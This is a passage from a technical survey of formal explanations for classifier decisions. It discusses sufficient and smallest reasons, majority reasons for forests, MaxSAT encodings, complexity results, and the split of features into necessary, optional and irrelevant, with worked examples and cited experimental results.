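Ji and Darwiche divide each numeric column into intervals and treat it as one feature with several possible values. This must be part of why their counts are so far below those for single trees. Iris has four columns, so no decision on it could have more than 6 reasons, and each of the 22 decisions they explained had exactly one. Ionosphere has the most columns and by far the most reasons, and listing them took an average of 77 seconds per decision even with the circuit already built.

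They also measured how many features have to change to flip each decision. On the ring dataset, the forests' decisions have 132 reasons on average, but flipping a decision takes only 1.21 changes on average. Since every flip takes at least one change, at least 78% of the decisions flip after a single well-chosen change. Every reason for such a decision includes the feature that was changed. By contrast, in the previous section's classifier, which only counts features, decisions with many reasons were clear and hard to overturn.

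Takemura and colleagues report much larger numbers for forests of 100 trees, but they count majority reasons, not sufficient reasons. A majority reason is a minimal set of features that guarantees the votes of more than half of the trees, and those trees must be the same for every input that shares the features. This is stricter than guaranteeing the forest's output. Suppose a forest has three trees, where the first votes yes if c is on, the second if d is on, and the third if d is off. With c and d both on, the forest outputs yes, and c alone guarantees this because one of the other two trees always votes yes. The only sufficient reason is therefore {c}. But c guarantees the vote of only one particular tree, so the only majority reason is {c, d}, even though d isn't needed to guarantee the forest's output.

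Their program found an average of 72,112 majority reasons per decision on the Adult dataset and 133,277.5 on a dataset about advertising. These averages cover only the decisions where the program finished within 100 seconds, which was 6.4% of all the forest decisions they tried. They leave out the harder decisions, so they don't describe forests in general. We also can't convert them into numbers of sufficient reasons, because several majority reasons can shrink to the same sufficient reason.

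### Neural networks and photographs

None of these counts comes from a neural network. A search that finds reasons one at a time needs at least one sufficiency check for each, and for a neural network a single check can take a long time. A photograph also has far more features than a 10 × 10 picture.

Researchers who look for several sufficient regions in one photograph therefore usually replace the guarantee with a quick test. They cover everything outside a region with a baseline, such as grey, black or a blurred copy of the picture, and run the classifier once. The region passes if the classifier gives the same class with a confidence above a chosen threshold.

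A sufficiency check covers every way of filling in the free pixels, while the masking test tries only one. With ten free pixels and 256 brightness levels for each, there are about 10²⁴ ways. A sufficient set always passes the masking test if the baseline is an allowed input, but a set that passes need not be sufficient. For example, suppose a classifier outputs yes if two pixels are equal, and both are black in the picture. If the baseline is also black, covering both pixels changes nothing, so even the empty set passes, although the only sufficient reason consists of both pixels.

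The two standards agree for some classifiers. If switching a feature off can never turn a no into a yes, then switching off everything outside a region is the worst case for a yes, so if the decision is still yes, the region guarantees it. Image classifiers generally don't have this property.

The number of regions also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the class. Suppose that a classifier's confidence is the share of its 20 features that are on, and that all 20 are on in the input and off in the baseline. With a threshold of 50%, any 10 features are enough, which gives 184,756 minimal regions. With a threshold of 90%, a region needs 18 features, which gives 190. If we keep the 50% threshold but build regions only from five fixed blocks of four features, any three blocks are enough, which gives 10 regions. If we instead require that the regions share no features, there can be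 at most two at the 50% threshold.

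## Reporting one reason: any minimal one or the smallest

When a decision has thousands or billions of sufficient reasons, the simplest report gives just one. A program can return the first reason it finds, or it can search for a smallest one, with the fewest features. Bassan and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because a reason with no superfluous features is not necessarily a smallest one.

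### The case for any reason

Every sufficient reason, whether or not it is a smallest one, guarantees the decision equally and contains no unnecessary features. The deletion method finds a sufficient reason with at most one sufficiency check per feature, but for larger models the computation each check requires matters a great deal.

Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) measured how much computation it takes to find one reason for classifiers that label MNIST pictures with one of the ten digits, in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*. Their models were boosted trees and rule ensembles, which are lists of if-then rules. Each rule adds a weight to the score of a class when its conditions hold, and the class with the highest total wins. The rule ensembles had between 15,000 and 20,000 rules and classified at least 95% of the test pictures correctly. Each time the deletion method tries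 to drop a pixel, a solver has to check whether any of the nine other classes could overtake the winner.

Hu and colleagues started from the method in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022), which treats each check as an optimisation problem. The solver looks for the input that gives a rival class its largest lead over the predicted class. If that lead is negative for every rival, the features still held fixed are sufficient. Hu and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a yes/no check of whether the rival can catch up at all. This requires whole-number weights, so they rounded the weights and scaled them up.

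| Model | Weights | Average time for one reason | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule ensembles | one decimal place | 24 seconds | 2 to 5 points lower |
| Boosted trees | one decimal place | 144 seconds | at most 0.1 point |
| Rule ensembles | two decimal places | 1,064 seconds | at most 0.1 point |
| Boosted trees | not rounded (older method) | 3,773 seconds | none |

The averages cover only the pictures that the program finished within two hours, which was nearly all of them in these four rows. With boosted trees rounded to two decimal places, it usually didn't finish. Hu and colleagues emphasise the speed of rule ensembles, but among the models that kept their accuracy, boosted trees rounded to one decimal place were the fastest to explain. In either case the guarantee applies to the rounded model, so the time saving is real only if the rounded model makes the decisions.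 Computing time hardly matters for data in table form, since every method took less than a second on average on 21 such datasets.

### The case for the smallest reason

A sufficient reason that fixes fewer features is easier to read, and Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) observe in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that it also gives more information about the decision. With n yes/no features, a reason that fixes k of them covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs, so a reason with one feature fewer covers twice as many. The orchid's shorter reason covers 4 of the 16 possible plants, and the longer one covers 2.

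A shorter reason can cover fewer inputs than a longer one when features have many values. Fixing one feature that has 100 possible values covers 1% of the inputs, while fixing three yes/no features covers 12.5%.

The other advantage of a smallest reason is that its length doesn't depend on how the program ran. Two deletion runs with different orders can return reasons of different lengths, but correct searches for a smallest reason always return reasons of the same length. This also leaves less room for someone to deliberately pick a convenient reason.

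A reason's length depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose a classifier outputs yes for members and for anyone aged between 21 and 40, and the instance is a 30-year-old member. Membership is the smallest reason if the features are yes/no tests, because the age range takes two tests, but membership and age tie at one feature each if the features are columns.

In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2022) prefer shorter reasons only if everything else is equal, and add that the quality of an explanation depends on the person who asked for it.

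### Finding the smallest reason for the orchid

For decision trees, Audemard and colleagues turn the search for a smallest reason into a partial MaxSAT problem, in which a solution must meet every hard condition and as many soft conditions as possible. Several general-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

The encoding has one true/false variable per feature, which is true if the feature is in the reason. For the orchid, it works as follows.

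1. **Hard conditions.** To block every path to a no, the reason must contain at least one member of each of the seven sets from the first section: {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄}, {x₂, x₃, x₄}, {x₂, x₄}, {x₃, x₄} and {x₄}.
2. **Soft conditions.** There are four: leave out x₁, leave out x₂, leave out x₃, leave out x₄. Every feature in the reason breaks one of them, so the solution that breaks the fewest is the shortest sufficient set.
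3. **Solving.** The set {x₄} forces x₄ into the reason. The sets {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are still without a member, and adding x₁ takes care of both. The solution {x₁, x₄} breaks two soft conditions. No solution can break fewer, because {x₄} and {x₁, x₂} have no feature in common and each needs a member.
4. **Looking for others.** To find out whether another reason is equally short, the program adds two hard conditions: x₁ and x₄ must not both be in the reason, and the reason must have two features. No solution remains, so {x₁, x₄} is the only smallest reason.

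The encoding doesn't need a condition against superfluous features. If a solution had one, leaving it out would give a shorter solution.

Audemard and colleagues repeat the fourth step to list all the smallest reasons for a decision, up to a limit they set at 10,000.

### How hard the search is

The method relies on a solver because nobody knows a fast way to find a smallest reason for every tree. Barceló and colleagues proved that checking whether a decision has a sufficient set of at most k features is NP-complete for decision trees, by showing that a fast method would also solve a known hard problem about graphs. The problem is harder for neural networks, where they proved it Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Audemard and colleagues later proved that it is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for random forests.

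| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-complete |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An algorithm is "fast" if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. For a tree, checking a proposed set is quick, and the difficulty is that there are so many sets. For a forest or a neural network, checking even one set is hard. Most computer scientists expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step.

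The orchid's encoding also doesn't carry over to forests. It needs one hard condition for each path to a no, and Audemard and colleagues prove that some forests have no equivalent list of conditions of manageable length. A program can instead find the conditions as it goes, using the previous section's search that collects contrastive explanations, as long as it always proposes a smallest set that hits all of those found so far. The first proposal to pass the sufficiency check is a smallest reason, because every reason hits every contrastive explanation and so can't be smaller than the smallest set that hits the ones found so far.

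In the worst case this takes an enormous number of proposals, but sometimes very few. In the 21-feature example, the program first proposes the empty set, which fails and gives a contrastive explanation such as {z, a₁, b₁}. If it then proposes {a₁}, that fails too and gives another, such as {z, a₂, b₂}. Only z is in both sets, so the program next proposes {z}, which passes.

In practice, smallest reasons are much harder to find for forests. Audemard and colleagues searched for them on 15 datasets, with 250 instances from each and a limit of 600 seconds per instance. Their program found one for only 10 instances, all from the COMPAS dataset.

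### Linear classifiers, where sorting is enough

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose four yes/no features have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, all four are on, and the output is yes if the total is at least 4. Fixing some features at on guarantees a total of at least the sum of their weights, whatever values the other features take. We can therefore find a smallest reason by fixing features in order of decreasing weight until that sum reaches 4. The first feature is enough, so the smallest reason is {x₁}.

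The deletion method can fail to find a smallest reason. If it tries the features from left to right, it drops x₁, because the other three still guarantee a total of 6. It then has to keep x₂, drops x₃ and keeps x₄, which gives {x₂, x₄}. If it tries the features with the smallest gains first, it drops x₄, x₃ and x₂ and returns {x₁}. This order always gives a smallest reason for a linear classifier, because dropping the smallest gains first removes the most features. Some order also gives a smallest reason for a decision tree, but finding that order is as hard as finding the reason.

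Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, extend the sorting method to linear classifiers that can decline to answer when the total is too close to the boundary. When the classifier answers, sorting still works with a stricter threshold. When it declines, the reason has to keep the total between two limits. A feature that helps greatly with one limit may do nothing for the other, so sorting by a single ranking no longer works, and they use an optimisation solver instead.

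On MNIST pictures of a 3 or an 8, a program that finds a smallest reason averaged 23 milliseconds when the classifier gave an answer and 167 milliseconds when it refused. An earlier method, which finds any minimal reason, took more than a minute in each case. This doesn't show that smallest reasons are faster to find in general, because the earlier method calls a solver once for each of the 784 pixels. For a linear classifier, each of those checks only requires adding up the worst case for every free feature.

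### How much shorter the smallest reason is

Finding a smallest reason is worth the effort only if it is noticeably shorter than the reason deletion returns. For the decision trees in the previous section, it usually isn't. In Audemard and colleagues' detailed results, the two methods gave reasons of the same median length on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the other, the recidivism dataset, the median was 14 features for deletion and 13 for a smallest reason. The longest reasons were the same length on all 12. Lengths can still differ on individual decisions when the medians are equal, but Audemard and colleagues report that deletion returned a smallest reason in many cases.

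Part of the explanation is that they ran the deletion method on the features along the instance's path, not on the whole instance, so it could only return reasons that lie within the path. In the full tree of depth 6 from the second section, where every subtree gives the instance the same answer, the path is itself a smallest reason, with 6 features. Starting from all 63 features, the deletion method can return a reason with as many as 32. The results therefore support starting the deletion method from the path when the classifier is a tree. They don't show that every reason is about as short as the smallest, and a forest or a neural network has no single path to start from.

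### When many reasons are equally short

A decision often has more than one smallest reason. The next table compares the number of smallest reasons with the total number of reasons for some of the same datasets.

| Dataset | Median number of reasons | Median number of smallest reasons | Largest number of smallest reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 16 | 2 | 21 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 144 |
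| Spambase | 15,712 | 4 | 384 |
| Christine | 63,108 | 2 | 4,096 |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 14,849,376 | 32 | 3,072 |
| Lending loan | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3 | 192 |

Requiring the smallest reason rules out almost all candidates, but a typical decision between a 3 and an 8 still has 32 smallest reasons. Audemard and colleagues reached their limit of 10,000 smallest reasons on 16 of the 1,000 decisions between a 4 and a 9. They reached the same limit on 5 decisions for farm ads and 3 for gisette, another dataset of handwritten digits. The median time to list the smallest reasons exceeded one second on only two of the 90 datasets.

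How much it helps to ask for a smallest reason depends on the classifier. The full tree of depth 6 can give a decision 3,263,442 reasons, of which only two have the smallest size, 6 features. In the classifier that outputs yes when at least 10 of 20 features are on, an instance with every feature on has 184,756 reasons, and all are smallest because each has 10 features. The classifier's features are interchangeable, so nothing about the classifier itself could favour one reason over another.

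Audemard and colleagues also prove that a small decision tree can have exponentially many smallest reasons. Their tree has a spine of k tests. If a spine test is on, the input moves to the next one. If it is off, the input goes to a side test, which outputs yes if on and no if off. The last spine test has no side test and itself outputs yes if on and no if off. The tree has n = 2k − 1 tests, each on a different feature, and all of them are on in the instance.

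A reason must contain the last spine test to guarantee the yes. For each earlier spine test, it must contain either that test, which keeps the input on the spine, or its side test, which gives a yes if the input leaves. These are k − 1 independent choices between two features, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ reasons. Each has exactly k features, so all of them are smallest reasons.

Since k − 1 equals (n − 1)/2, the tree has 2^((n−1)/2) smallest reasons. The proposition as printed gives 2^√(n−1), which doesn't follow from its proof and is far too low for larger trees. With 21 tests, the tree has 1,024 smallest reasons, while the printed formula gives about 22.

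### The 21-feature example under both rules

For the instance with all 21 features on, the smallest reason is {z}, the director's signature, which covers half of all possible inputs. Each of the other 1,024 reasons contains ten documents and covers one input in 1,024.

The deletion method may return any of the 1,025 reasons, depending on the order in which it tries the columns. Say it goes from left to right. If the columns are in the order z, a₁ to a₁₀, b₁ to b₁₀, it drops z, because the documents guarantee the yes, then drops all the a documents and has to keep all the b documents. If z is the last column, it drops every document and returns {z}.

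If the order is random, we can calculate how likely each result is. Each feature gets an independent random time between 0 and 1, and the program tries the features in order of time. Suppose the time for z is u.

- Before time u the program drops every document it tries, because it still holds z, which guarantees the yes.
- At time u it can drop z only if every pair still has at least one document. A given pair has lost both with probability u², so all ten pairs still have one with probability (1 − u²)¹⁰.
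- If the program drops z, it ends with one document from each pair. If it has to keep z, it drops all the remaining documents and returns {z}.

Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that the program drops z is the average of (1 − u²)¹⁰ over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − u²)¹⁰ du = (2/3) × (4/5) × (6/7) × … × (20/21) ≈ 0.27.

The method therefore returns {z} with probability about 0.73. The 1,024 other reasons are equally likely by symmetry, at about 1 in 3,800 each. We can check the formula on a classifier with a single pair, where the reasons are {z}, {a₁} and {b₁}. The product is 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for {z}. This is correct because the three features are interchangeable.

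So a random order finds the one short reason, {z}, much more often than a uniform random pick from the list would. The probability of finding {z} grows with the number of pairs, because it becomes more likely that some pair has lost both members by the time z comes up. With a hundred pairs, the probability is about 0.91. Repeating the method with new random orders also helps. With ten pairs and five independent random orders, the chance of never finding {z} is about 1 in 700.

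None of this helps if the director hasn't signed, because the 1,024 reasons that remain are all equally short.

### Rules for preferring some reasons

One can choose between reasons by saying which features one prefers to see in an explanation. A person may be able to confirm some features easily and others not at all, which can matter more than the length of the reason.

The MaxSAT encoding can express such preferences by giving each soft condition a weight. Features that are harder to confirm get larger weights, and the solver finds a reason with the lowest total weight. For example, a botanist with a pressed orchid that has lost its scent might give fragrance (x₁) a weight of 3 and every other feature a weight of 1. The reason {x₁, x₄} then has a total weight of 4 and {x₂, x₃, x₄} has a total weight of 3, so the botanist gets the longer reason. Finding a smallest reason is the special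 case in which all features have the same weight, so finding a reason with the lowest total weight for a tree is at least as hard.

A strict order of preference is much easier to apply, because the deletion method already uses one. Suppose we rank the features from least to most wanted and try to drop them in that order. The method drops a feature whenever at least one reason leaves out both that feature and all the features already dropped. The result is the one reason that best fits the ranking, and finding it takes only one check per feature.

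Although the result depends on the order, a fixed and published ranking makes it reproducible. The ranking also always leaves exactly one reason, whereas several can tie for shortest. But whoever sets the ranking decides which reason people see, and that reason can be long. In the 21-feature example, an office that ranks the signature as least wanted gets a ten-document reason every time.

### Majority reasons for random forests

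Finding even one sufficient reason for a random forest's decision can take a lot of computation, so Audemard and colleagues proposed the majority reasons of the previous section as an alternative in their 2022 paper. A program can check the guaranteed votes one tree at a time, so the deletion method needs no solver and runs in time proportional to the size of the forest. However, majority reasons can contain superfluous features. Audemard and colleagues prove that, with three or more trees, they can be arbitrarily longer than the sufficient reasons.

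Yet in most of their experiments the majority reasons were slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons, even though every majority reason contains a sufficient reason that is at least as short. This happened because of how they searched. For each instance they ran the fast deletion method with 50 random orders and kept the shortest result, while the solver that found the sufficient reasons returned a single one without trying to make it short. The comparison shows how repeated fast searches perform against one slower search, and is little evidence of which kind of reason is inherently shorter.

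A smallest majority reason is also easier to find than a smallest sufficient reason, although the problem is still NP-complete. The MaxSAT encoding for a single tree extends to a forest with one extra variable per tree, indicating whether that tree is in the guaranteed majority. The conditions from a tree's paths apply only if the tree is in this majority, which must contain more than half of the trees. If the solver runs out of time, its best solution so far still guarantees the decision, and after 10 seconds this solution was often much shorter than the sufficient reason.

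Shorter did not always mean short. On gisette, with forests of 85 trees, even the shortest of these reasons had more than 200 features.

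## Reporting the features in every reason and in none

A program can describe all the reasons for a decision without listing them. Audemard and colleagues propose sorting the features into three groups and reporting the groups instead of a single reason. Necessary features are in every reason, irrelevant features are in none, and optional features are in some but not all.

For the orchid, x₄ is necessary, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are optional, and no feature is irrelevant. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives an example with all three groups. A decision tree recommends films by their duration, rating, year and whether they are historical. Its recommendation of one 90-minute film from 2005 has two sufficient reasons, {duration, rating} and {duration, year}. Duration is therefore necessary, rating and year are optional, and the historical genre is irrelevant.

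The split limits how different two reasons can be. Suppose a program returns the reason S. Any other reason contains all the necessary features, so it can lack only optional features in S and add only optional features outside S. If both groups are small, Audemard and colleagues regard S as a good representative of all the reasons.

The necessary features usually don't explain a decision by themselves. If a decision has more than one reason, its necessary features can't guarantee it, because if they did, they would be the only reason. For example, x₄ is in both of the orchid's reasons, but a plant with only x₄ gets a no.

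### Necessity takes one check

A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. To prove this, suppose first that changing feature i alone can't change the decision. Then the other features together are sufficient, and the deletion method shrinks them to a reason without i, so i is not necessary. Conversely, if i is not necessary, some reason leaves it out. That reason guarantees the decision whatever value i takes, so changing i alone can't change the decision.

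Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, conclude that one sufficiency check determines whether feature i is necessary. Feature i is necessary if all the other features together are not sufficient.

This check is much easier than most because only one feature is free. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that we can run the classifier once for each other value of the feature. A yes/no feature takes one run, even in a neural network, where checking an arbitrary set is coNP-complete. A numeric feature may have infinitely many values, but a decision tree compares it with only a few thresholds, so trying one value from each interval between them is enough. For trees, Capdevielle and Cifuentes also give a method that finds all the necessary features in time proportional to the size of the tree plus the number of features.

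### Relevance takes a search

A feature is relevant if at least one reason contains it, and checking a single set of features is not enough, in general, to determine this. If the deletion method returns a reason without the feature, deleting features in a different order might still return one with it.

Huang and colleagues instead look for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when feature i is removed. We can call such a set a witness. Every reason inside a witness must contain i, because otherwise the witness would still be sufficient without i. Any reason that contains i is itself a witness, so i is relevant exactly when a witness exists. Testing one candidate takes two sufficiency checks, but with n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ candidates.

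The search can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true. Huang and colleagues prove this by building a classifier from the formula. It has two features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and one extra feature, e. The classifier outputs yes if both features of some variable are on, or if e is on and the formula is true when we read its variables from the other features. In the instance being explained, every feature is on.

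The two features of any one variable together guarantee the yes, so e would be superfluous in a reason that contained both. A reason that contains e therefore has at most one feature per variable, which amounts to choosing true or false, and it guarantees the yes only if these choices make the formula true. Conversely, any choices that make the formula true give a witness for e. So e is relevant exactly when the formula can be true. One run of the classifier with e off shows whether e is necessary. In that run the pairs still give a yes, so e is not necessary.

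Deciding relevance is harder still for a DNF classifier, which is a list of rules that outputs yes when the conditions of at least one rule hold. Even checking a witness is hard, because some combination of the free features might make every rule fail at once. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier result that relevance for these classifiers is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Finding a smallest reason in a random forest is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

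The table compares the two questions for classifiers with yes/no features.

| Classifier | Is the feature necessary? | Is the feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast | fast |
| Monotone classifier | fast | NP-complete |
| Decision diagram that tests a feature at most once per path | fast | NP-complete |
| DNF classifier | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Random forest or neural network | fast | no harder than Σ₂ᵖ |

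Capdevielle and Cifuentes say it is an open question how hard it is to decide whether a feature is relevant in diagrams where every path tests the features in the same order.

### Reading the split off a decision tree

Checking whether a feature is relevant is fast for decision trees, because a program can list all the contrastive explanations for a decision, and a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one of them.

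Suppose feature i belongs to the contrastive explanation Y. If we free all of Y except i, the decision can't change, because no smaller part of Y allows a change. The set of features still fixed, which includes i, is therefore sufficient. If we free i as well, the decision can change, so that set is a witness for i. Conversely, suppose i belongs to a reason S. Without i, S is no longer sufficient, so some contrastive explanation shares no feature with the rest of S. But every contrastive explanation shares a feature with S, so this one must contain i.

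Audemard and colleagues therefore derive the split from the contrastive explanations, which can be computed from the tree's paths as in the first section. A feature that forms a contrastive explanation alone is necessary, the other features in the contrastive explanations are optional, and the rest are irrelevant. For the orchid, the sets {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} give the split above. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend the method to numeric columns. They put its running time at the number of features times the square of the tree's size, which is more than Audemard and colleagues state but still manageable.

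The split doesn't show which optional features occur together. In the orchid, x₁ and x₂ are both optional, but no reason contains both. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that deciding whether some reason contains every feature in a given set is NP-complete even for trees. Their method for deciding this is practical only when the set is very small.

### Searching for a witness

For monotone classifiers, Huang and colleagues use a method known as abstraction refinement. It starts with a loose description of the sets that could be witnesses and tightens the description after every failed guess. To decide whether feature t is relevant, the program repeats these steps:

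1. Ask a solver for a set P that contains t and meets all the conditions collected so far. If there is none, t is irrelevant.
2. Check whether P is sufficient. For a monotone classifier this takes two runs, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every input in between.
3. If P is not sufficient, add the condition that future sets must include at least one feature outside P. This excludes P and all its subsets, which can't be sufficient either.
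4. If P is sufficient, check it again with t free. If the decision can now change, P is a witness and t is relevant.
5. If the decision still can't change, add the condition that future sets must leave out at least one feature of P other than t. This excludes P and all larger sets, which don't need t either.

One of their examples is a classifier with four yes/no features that outputs yes if at least two of the first three are on. In the instance, all four are on. To test feature 1, the program might first propose {1}, which is not sufficient, and then {1, 2}, which is sufficient but would not be without feature 1. This shows in two rounds that feature 1 is relevant.

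Feature 4 takes longer, because the classifier ignores it and the program has to rule out every possible witness:

| Round | Proposed set | Result | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {4} | not sufficient | include 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | {1, 4} | not sufficient | include 2 or 3 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 4} | sufficient without 4 | leave out 1 or 2 |
| 4 | {1, 3, 4} | sufficient without 4 | leave out 1 or 3 |
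| 5 | {2, 3, 4} | sufficient without 4 | leave out 2 or 3 |
| 6 | {2, 4} | not sufficient | include 1 or 3 |
| 7 | {3, 4} | not sufficient | include 1 or 2 |

After round 7, a set would need two of the first three features to meet the "include" conditions, but the "leave out" conditions allow only one. No set can meet both, so feature 4 is irrelevant. The run printed in the paper reaches the same result but ends after round 5, because it wrongly treats {2, 3, 4} as not sufficient.

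Huang and colleagues tested the method on deep lattice networks, which are neural networks designed to be monotone. They trained one network on each of five tabular datasets, picked 200 instances per network and asked whether one random feature was relevant for each instance. It was relevant in 35% to 74% of cases, depending on the dataset. Each query took 1.4 to 8.3 seconds on average and 40 seconds at most. The solver proposed at most 291 sets for one feature, and at least 97% of the time went into running the network.

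For certain logical circuits, they wrote the whole question as one formula that a solver can answer in a single call. The formula contains two copies of the circuit. In the first, the proposed set is fixed and the output must stay the same. In the second, t is also free and the output must be able to change. Their eleven circuits had between 183 and 513 features. The average time per question was below 23 seconds for each circuit, although one question took almost 16 minutes. Between 85% and 100% of the features they asked about were relevant, so the split would have excluded few features. But they generated the instances at random and used circuits learned from data to model probabilities, so these shares may not be typical of classifiers in use.

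### Features that matter for some input

Necessity and relevance concern one decision. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also define usefulness, which concerns the classifier as a whole. A feature is useful if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input. This means that the feature is necessary for at least one input, and they prove that it also means the feature is relevant for at least one input.

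A necessary feature is always relevant. Conversely, a feature that is relevant for some instance is necessary for some input. Suppose feature i belongs to a reason S for an instance. S is not sufficient without i, so some input agrees with the instance on the rest of S but gets a different class. This input must have a different value for i, because otherwise it would agree with the instance on all of S and get the same class. Changing only its value for i to the instance's value makes it agree on all of S, which changes its class to the instance's, so i is necessary for that input.

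Every optional feature is therefore necessary for some other input. In the 21-feature example with every feature on, document a₁ is not necessary, because the director's signature and the other documents make up for its loss. But a₁ is necessary for an applicant who has every document except b₁ and lacks the signature.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes also score each feature by the number of inputs for which it is necessary. In the 21-feature example, the signature z is necessary whenever at least one pair has both members off, which holds for 1 − (3/4)¹⁰ or about 94% of all inputs. A document is necessary for only (1/4) × (3/4)⁹ or about 1.9%. The score separates the signature from the documents, but a feature's score is the same for every applicant.

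For decision trees with yes/no features, a program can calculate the score in time proportional to the square of the tree's size. Capdevielle and Cifuentes trained 20 trees on each of three datasets and compared the scores with SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features. On the California housing and bike sharing datasets, the two methods always agreed on the top feature. On Adult they never did, because SHAP ranked "relationship" first and the new score ranked capital gain first. Capdevielle and Cifuentes count this in favour of their score because, by their reading, other people's analyses also rank capital gain first. This is weak evidence, since those analyses are of the data and not of these trees.

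### Facets and a query language

Since the early 1990s, researchers who study logical abduction have asked which hypotheses are necessary or relevant. In *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025) study facets, the hypotheses that belong to some minimal explanations but not to all. Facets correspond to the optional features of a decision.

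In their example, Pedro wants to join the usual Wednesday sailing race, but nobody is out on the water. He knows that there is no race on a Wednesday if it is calm or stormy, and that it rains on Wednesdays. The minimal explanations are {Wednesday, calm} and {Wednesday, storm}. Wednesday is necessary, calm and storm are facets, and rain is irrelevant.

A decision has facets exactly when it has more than one reason. No reason contains another, so any two reasons each have a feature that the other lacks. Schmidt and colleagues find that recognising a facet is often not much harder than deciding whether any explanation exists, whereas counting explanations is extremely hard. Deciding whether two explanations differ by more than a given amount is also much harder, and is NP-hard even when the background knowledge contains only statements of the form "if x, then y". These results are about knowledge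 bases and don't automatically apply to classifiers.

The idea of a facet comes from logic programs with many solutions, where a user can narrow down the solutions by requiring or forbidding one item at a time. A person could explore the reasons for a decision in the same way. In the 21-feature example, forbidding z leaves the 1,024 reasons made of documents, and also forbidding a₁ leaves the 512 that contain b₁. Forbidding features takes little computation, because one sufficiency check on the remaining features shows whether any reason is left. Requiring a feature is as hard as deciding whether it is relevant.

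Arenas and colleagues developed ExplAIner as a general language for such questions, so that nobody has to design a new algorithm for each one. Its queries are about partial instances, which fix some features and leave the others open. A query can test whether one partial instance extends another, which of two fixes more features, and whether the classifier answers yes to every way of filling in a partial instance, or no to every way. The language can express "every sufficient set contains this feature" and "some reason contains this feature". It also allows "and" and "not" between queries, so it can express "relevant but not necessary".

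Arenas and colleagues prove that answering any fixed ExplAIner query takes a fixed number of solver calls, however large the classifier is, provided that sufficiency checks are fast, as they are for decision trees and some kinds of circuit. Each call can still take a long time. An earlier language, FOIL, can express sufficient reasons, but they prove that no FOIL query can pick out the smallest ones, even for decision trees.

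### The split in trained decision trees

Audemard and colleagues computed the necessary and relevant features for the decisions of the trees in the section on trained classifiers. One MNIST digit had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons but only 94 relevant features, 6 of them necessary. Each feature tests a single pixel, so at least 690 of the image's 784 pixels appear in none of the reasons. The paper shows the result as a picture with dark dots for the necessary pixels and light dots for the other relevant ones.

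The next table covers eight of their datasets. The number of tests is an average over each dataset's ten trees, and the other figures are medians over the decisions.

| Dataset | Tests in a tree | Features in a reason | Necessary features | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 46 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Contraceptive | 89 | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| Recidivism | 148 | 14 | 6 | 60 |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 251 | 19 | 8 | 93.5 |
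| Farm ads | 265 | 20 | 16 | 73 |
| Lending loan | 1,131 | 16 | 8 | 226 |
| Bank marketing | 1,433 | 14 | 3 | 247 |
| Adult | 2,975 | 16 | 7 | 263 |

In a typical decision, between 59% and 91% of the tests in the tree are irrelevant. The split doesn't require counting the reasons, so it is also available for Adult and bank marketing, where the counting program often ran out of time.

The necessary features are more informative for some datasets than for others. For farm ads they make up about 16 of the 20 features in a typical reason, so any two reasons for the same decision share most of their features. For bank marketing they make up about 3 of 14, and the other 11 can come from more than 240 optional features, so a person who sees only the split knows little about any one reason.

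These figures would change if the features were columns instead of tests. In the earlier example of the 25-year-old with a low income, the reasons in terms of tests are {at most 30} and {at most 40, low income}, so no test is necessary and all three are relevant. In terms of columns, age is necessary and income is irrelevant.

### When every feature is optional

The main objection to the split is that it becomes uninformative when the evidence is fully redundant. In the 21-feature example with everything on, the contrastive explanations are the ten sets {z, aᵢ, bᵢ}. No feature is necessary, because none of these sets is a single feature, and none is irrelevant, because together the sets cover all 21. The report therefore consists of 21 features labelled optional. The signature gets the same label as each document, although the signature alone guarantees the approval and a document needs nine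 others.

Very different decisions can also have the same split. Suppose again that 21 features are all on. A classifier that requires at least one of them has 21 reasons with one feature each, and a classifier that requires at least 11 has 352,716 reasons with 11 features each. In both cases every feature is optional.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes acknowledge that relevance may not be strong enough to rank features, since many can be relevant, and that necessity may be too strict a condition to suit explanation well.

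The split becomes more informative as redundancy disappears. The next table shows this for different instances that the 21-feature classifier labels yes.

| Instance | Reasons | Necessary | Optional | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 1,025 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Only z off | 1,024 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| z and all a on, all b off | 2 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
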